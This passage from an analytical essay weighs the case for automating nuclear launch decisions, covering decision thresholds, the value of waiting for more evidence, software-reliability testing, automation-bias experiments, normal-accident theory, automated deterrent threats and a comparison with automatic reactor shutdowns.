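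Supporters of prompt launch reply that surviving warheads are useless if nobody can order their use. In a review of a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, Blair wrote that the numerous secret studies of decapitation Schlosser had obtained all reached the same conclusion: a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that official policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks, but that in practice planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch".

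Blair opposed prompt launch, so he may not present its supporters' reasons at their strongest, but Butler had run the forces himself. Paul Davis recalled a more reassuring assessment from the 1980s, which held that massive retaliation would still follow a Soviet first strike. The dispute is mainly about whether leaders and communications would survive, so it is at least as good a reason to spend money on protecting them as to launch sooner.

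Prompt launch might not solve the problem. Blair points out that missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast, with flight times of about six minutes, could have destroyed Washington before anyone told the president, so a launch that depended on his decision would have come too late. This is the best argument for handing the decision to a machine, but it applies only if the surviving forces could not retaliate later.

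A known readiness to launch at once might also deter an attack. To account for this, a government has to compare whole policies, not just its options after a warning. For a government that considers a real attack and a mistaken launch equally bad, prompt launch is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Nobody has reliably measured either effect.

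### The value of waiting

Economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied a similar problem: how to decide on an irreversible project when its consequences are uncertain. One example is whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Developers who leave the land alone now can still build next year, but they cannot restore it after building. Leaving it alone therefore has extra value, because people can learn more before they commit. Postponing a project can be right even if its expected benefits already exceed its costs.

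The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Its guidance lists three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

The same reasoning means that passing the threshold is not always enough to justify a launch. Suppose that $H$ is 1,000 times $B$ and that the probability of an attack has reached 99.95%. A second sensor will report in five minutes. It would detect 99 in 100 real attacks and would falsely report an attack in 1 of every 100 harmless events. Counting in units of $B$, the expected values are

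$$\text{launch now:}\quad 0.9995-0.0005\times 1{,}000\approx 0.50$$

$$\text{wait, then launch if confirmed:}\quad 0.9995\times 0.99-0.0005\times 0.01\times 1{,}000\approx 0.98$$

Waiting is worth almost twice as much if the delay does no harm, and it remains the better choice unless the five minutes would reduce $B$ by about half. If the second sensor then reports no attack, the probability of an attack is still about 95%, but that is below the threshold, so the leader should hold fire.

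Waiting is risky when the forces, the leaders or the lines that carry their orders may not survive. The economists' argument depends on being able to act later, and a missile destroyed in its silo can no longer be launched. Waiting also gains nothing if no better evidence is coming, as when a British submarine captain's only receiver has broken. During an attack the evidence may get worse, because the enemy is destroying the sensors.

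The missile outage of 2010 exposed another weakness of delays built into equipment. The half-hour timer is meant to let one surviving Minuteman crew launch all 50 missiles in its squadron after an attack has destroyed the other four crews. But the equipment allows the launch if no veto arrives from those crews before the timer runs out, so the delay is useful only if a veto can get through.

### Three million trials

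Before automating a launch, a government would want evidence that the system meets the threshold. Suppose it demands that the system launch by mistake in fewer than one in a million harmless events. If the system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the method used earlier for NORAD's conferences gives the number needed for 95% confidence:

$$(1-10^{-6})^n=0.05,\qquad n\approx 3\text{ million}$$

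A single mistake during the tests would raise the required number of trials to about 4.7 million. If engineers then corrected the program, strictly speaking they would have to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this kind of calculation at NASA to systems such as flight controls. To check a failure rate of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which bugs disappear does not help much. In one program from an earlier experiment, the last bug engineers would have to find would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems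 of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability that can be scientifically justified is "relatively modest".

A launch system would be easier to test in one respect, because it would make few decisions. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can check a slow system if they can run it much faster than real time. If a computer took a tenth of a second to process each simulated warning, three million trials would take three and a half days. But the trials must resemble the events the system will face. Collecting three million real warnings would take about 30,000 years at the rate at which NORAD held threat conferences in 1979 and 1980. Simulated warnings might leave out an unforeseen cause, such as the solar radio burst of 1967.

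Nor could these trials show that the system would recognise a real attack, because nobody can stage representative ones.

The statistics are even less reliable against an adversary, because an error rate measured on random events does not apply to events the adversary chooses. A program that fails on one input in a billion will fail every time if an enemy discovers that input and can send it. A third country or a terrorist group might imitate an attack to start a war between two other countries. An attacker might also suppress the signals of a real attack or forge reassuring ones. For instance, a system like Perimeter might stay inactive if someone faked a working link to the General Staff after the real one had failed.

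### How people respond to a machine's advice

The usual answer to unreliable software is to have a person check it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how well this works in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 students had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Another comparison of people with and without an automated aid, *Automation*, found that the aid slightly improved performance on events where it made no error.Aids therefore helped a little when they were right, but people using them lost the habit of checking for errors.

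Students in a basic simulator may not behave like officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) comes closer to the military case. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from the nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

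The analysis of errors used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds analyzed and the civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

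Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of the counted rounds, but this figure may be misleading. There were 2,108 counted rounds, about as many as the design would produce if every easy round with AI advice were counted, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, many of the apparent rejections could be people keeping an answer that was already right.

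The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of this description, so the cadets were trusting the description itself, though Kahn and colleagues see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An official assurance that warning software had passed its tests might influence officers in the same way, whether or not the tests were good.

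Specialists make these mistakes too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but they also abandoned correct judgements for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure the experts relied more on the AI, which made these errors larger but no more frequent. More experienced experts relied on it less.

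The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they already thought well of AI.

Some research on automation bias may overstate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, and three studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A warning officer has strong reason to be careful, but has never seen a real attack to compare with what the screen shows.

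Even an imperfect human check can greatly reduce the testing that software needs. Suppose an officer would accept 8% of the software's mistakes, close to the cadets' rate. Mistaken launches would then stay below one in a million harmless events if the software alone was wrong in fewer than 1 of every 80,000. Showing this would take about 240,000 trials instead of three million. But the cadets could see the aircraft themselves, so we can't use their rate to predict how often an officer who sees only the software's conclusion would accept its mistakes.

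### The cases left for people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about factories and power plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explains why the operator's job may become harder as the machine improves. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then gets little practice, but needs more skill than average when something unusual goes wrong.

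Monitoring an automatic system does not replace practice in operating it. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system cannot prepare this way. If the computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

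In a warning centre, better software would dismiss most false alarms before anyone saw them. Officers would have fewer alarms to investigate, and the remaining false alarms would be those the software had failed to recognise. NORAD's staff had 147 threat conferences in 18 months, which suggested problems with the equipment but also gave the staff useful practice.

Written procedures are not enough, because they cannot cover every possible fault. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence. The officers in Perimeter's bunker would be in that position.

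Bainbridge recommends that operators practice on simulators and learn general strategies for unfamiliar problems, and notes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed her argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Simulated attacks would give warning officers practice, but would have the same limits as the simulations used to test software.

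### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Scholars disagree about how safe the larger organisations responsible for training and equipment can become. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are dangerous because their parts can interact in ways that nobody expects, and because they are "tightly coupled", meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little time to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

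Several safeguards in nuclear warning systems have themselves created a risk of false alarm. In 1980, messages meant to show that NORAD's lines were working produced false reports of an attack. Bombers flew near Thule so that their crews could report whether the radar station had been attacked, but one of them crashed and could have caused the kind of explosion it was there to report.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that run hazardous operations with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited backup equipment and people, constant training, a habit of learning from errors, and leaders who put safety first. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing if he sees danger.

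In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear forces. The forces had strict discipline, generous funding and many backups, so the hopeful theory should have fit them well, but Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He found a long series of dangerous incidents, some caused by safety measures, and organisations that often protected themselves from blame instead of learning from their errors.

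Blair cites a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None of the weapons detonated at full scale. Those who believe organisations can be reliable can point to the absence of a full-scale detonation, while followers of Perrow can point to the number of incidents, so the record does not settle the argument.

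The better test is whether an organisation can learn from experience as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers do. They handle aircraft every day, so they quickly see the results of their methods. A nuclear command has false alarms to learn from but no real attacks, and secrecy hides much of what it does learn. Until June 1980, NORAD did not record false data from its own computers. Learning from experience may therefore make routine work such as maintaining warheads reliable, but it gives little reason for confidence in a decision to retaliate.

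Automating that decision would tighten the coupling. A program can remove the errors of a tired or frightened officer, but it also removes the minutes in which someone at another command post might phone to say that the displays don't match. On Perrow's account, adding time between a warning and a launch would improve safety more than adding another automatic check.

### What automation does better

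The case for automation rests on speed, consistency, freedom from panic and credible deterrence, and they support automating different parts of the work.

Speed is most useful before anyone decides to launch. Software that quickly explains an alarm, or finds a working route for a message, gives the leader more time to think. Speed is a reason to automate the launch itself only if people cannot respond in time and the forces cannot wait. Bainbridge concluded that plant failures that develop within seconds, too quickly for an operator to help, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She added that if engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Applied to nuclear forces, her reasoning would mean changing any force that can survive only by launching before people can check a warning.

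A program's consistency is useful for following a known rule, such as not reporting an attack until data from two kinds of sensor agree. But it is dangerous when the rule leaves something out, because the program will make the same mistake whenever the omission matters.

People under stress sometimes reject a machine's correct judgement. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. This is good evidence for letting a machine challenge people who are about to fire, but much weaker evidence for letting the machine fire, because the power to stop the launch would have been enough to save the airliner.

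#### Automated threats

The deterrence argument is the only one that requires automating the launch itself. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) take their reasoning from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Adversaries may not believe a leader who threatens a nuclear attack that would get his own country destroyed. If he hands the decision to a computer, he can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

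*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment in which British Members of Parliament and members of the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia. Some also read that Russia had threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version of the threat Russian leaders controlled the weapons, and in another a computer would launch them automatically. The public was 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were 9 points more willing to back down when faced with it, but on average they found it no more believable.

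The threat also had drawbacks for Russia. It increased public support for military spending and reduced public support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental nuclear attack more likely.

These experiments measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, and the threat was meant to protect an invasion, not to deter a nuclear strike. They are still some evidence that automation can strengthen a threat. A real government would struggle to prove that its system existed, because it could not share the software without revealing weaknesses and would have a reason to bluff. If the bluff worked, the government would gain the deterrent benefit without automating anything, as a British prime minister does by keeping the letter of last resort secret. If deterrence failed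 anyway, an automatic launch would carry out the threat after it was too late to make it more credible.

The countries most tempted by automation may also be the least able to use it safely. Horowitz (2026) argues that a nuclear-armed state is less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident it is that it can retaliate. A state with vulnerable forces has a larger $B$, and so a lower threshold for launching. It may well also have fewer sensors and communication lines, which would make its false alarms harder to recognise.

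### Automatic shutdown of a reactor

Nuclear power stations already let machines shut down a reactor without waiting for a person. If instruments detect dangerous conditions, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, which engineers call a trip. Bainbridge writes that when a shutdown is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to automate it. She gives the pressurised-water reactor as an example where a failure can develop too quickly for an operator to respond.

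The formula for launching a missile also explains why engineers accept automatic trips. Suppose that a false trip costs $1 million in lost electricity and that a necessary one prevents $10 billion of damage (both figures are invented). The threshold is then

$$\frac{1\text{ million}}{1\text{ million}+10\text{ billion}}\approx 0.0001$$

The reactor should shut down if the chance of a dangerous fault exceeds 0.01%, whereas the leader in the earlier example should launch only if the chance of an attack exceeds 99.9%.

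| | Reactor trip | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a false alarm | Lost electricity and some wear on equipment | Nuclear war |
| Cost of waiting | Possible damage to the core within seconds | Depends on which forces and leaders would survive |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, by restarting the reactor | No |
| Evidence about performance | Regular tests and real trips | False alarms and simulations, but no real attacks |
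| Usual response to lost power or signals | The rods fall and the reactor stops | A fail-safe system holds; a fail-deadly one moves towards launch |

A trip carries some risk, because the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling, and a sudden loss of electricity can cause trouble elsewhere. Designers therefore commonly require two instrument channels to agree before the rods drop. Bainbridge contrasts plants that operators can shut down with an aircraft in flight, which pilots have to keep stable. Automatic shutdown is easy to justify for a reactor only because a stopped reactor is fairly safe.

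For nuclear forces, the closest equivalent to a trip would be an automatic block on launching. Software could withhold a launch recommendation while a sensor was faulty or two sources disagreed, and require a person to investigate. A false trip would then only cause a delay, which matters little to a country with submarines safely at sea. Authorised people would need to be able to override the block, because an enemy could otherwise prevent retaliation by making the sensors disagree.
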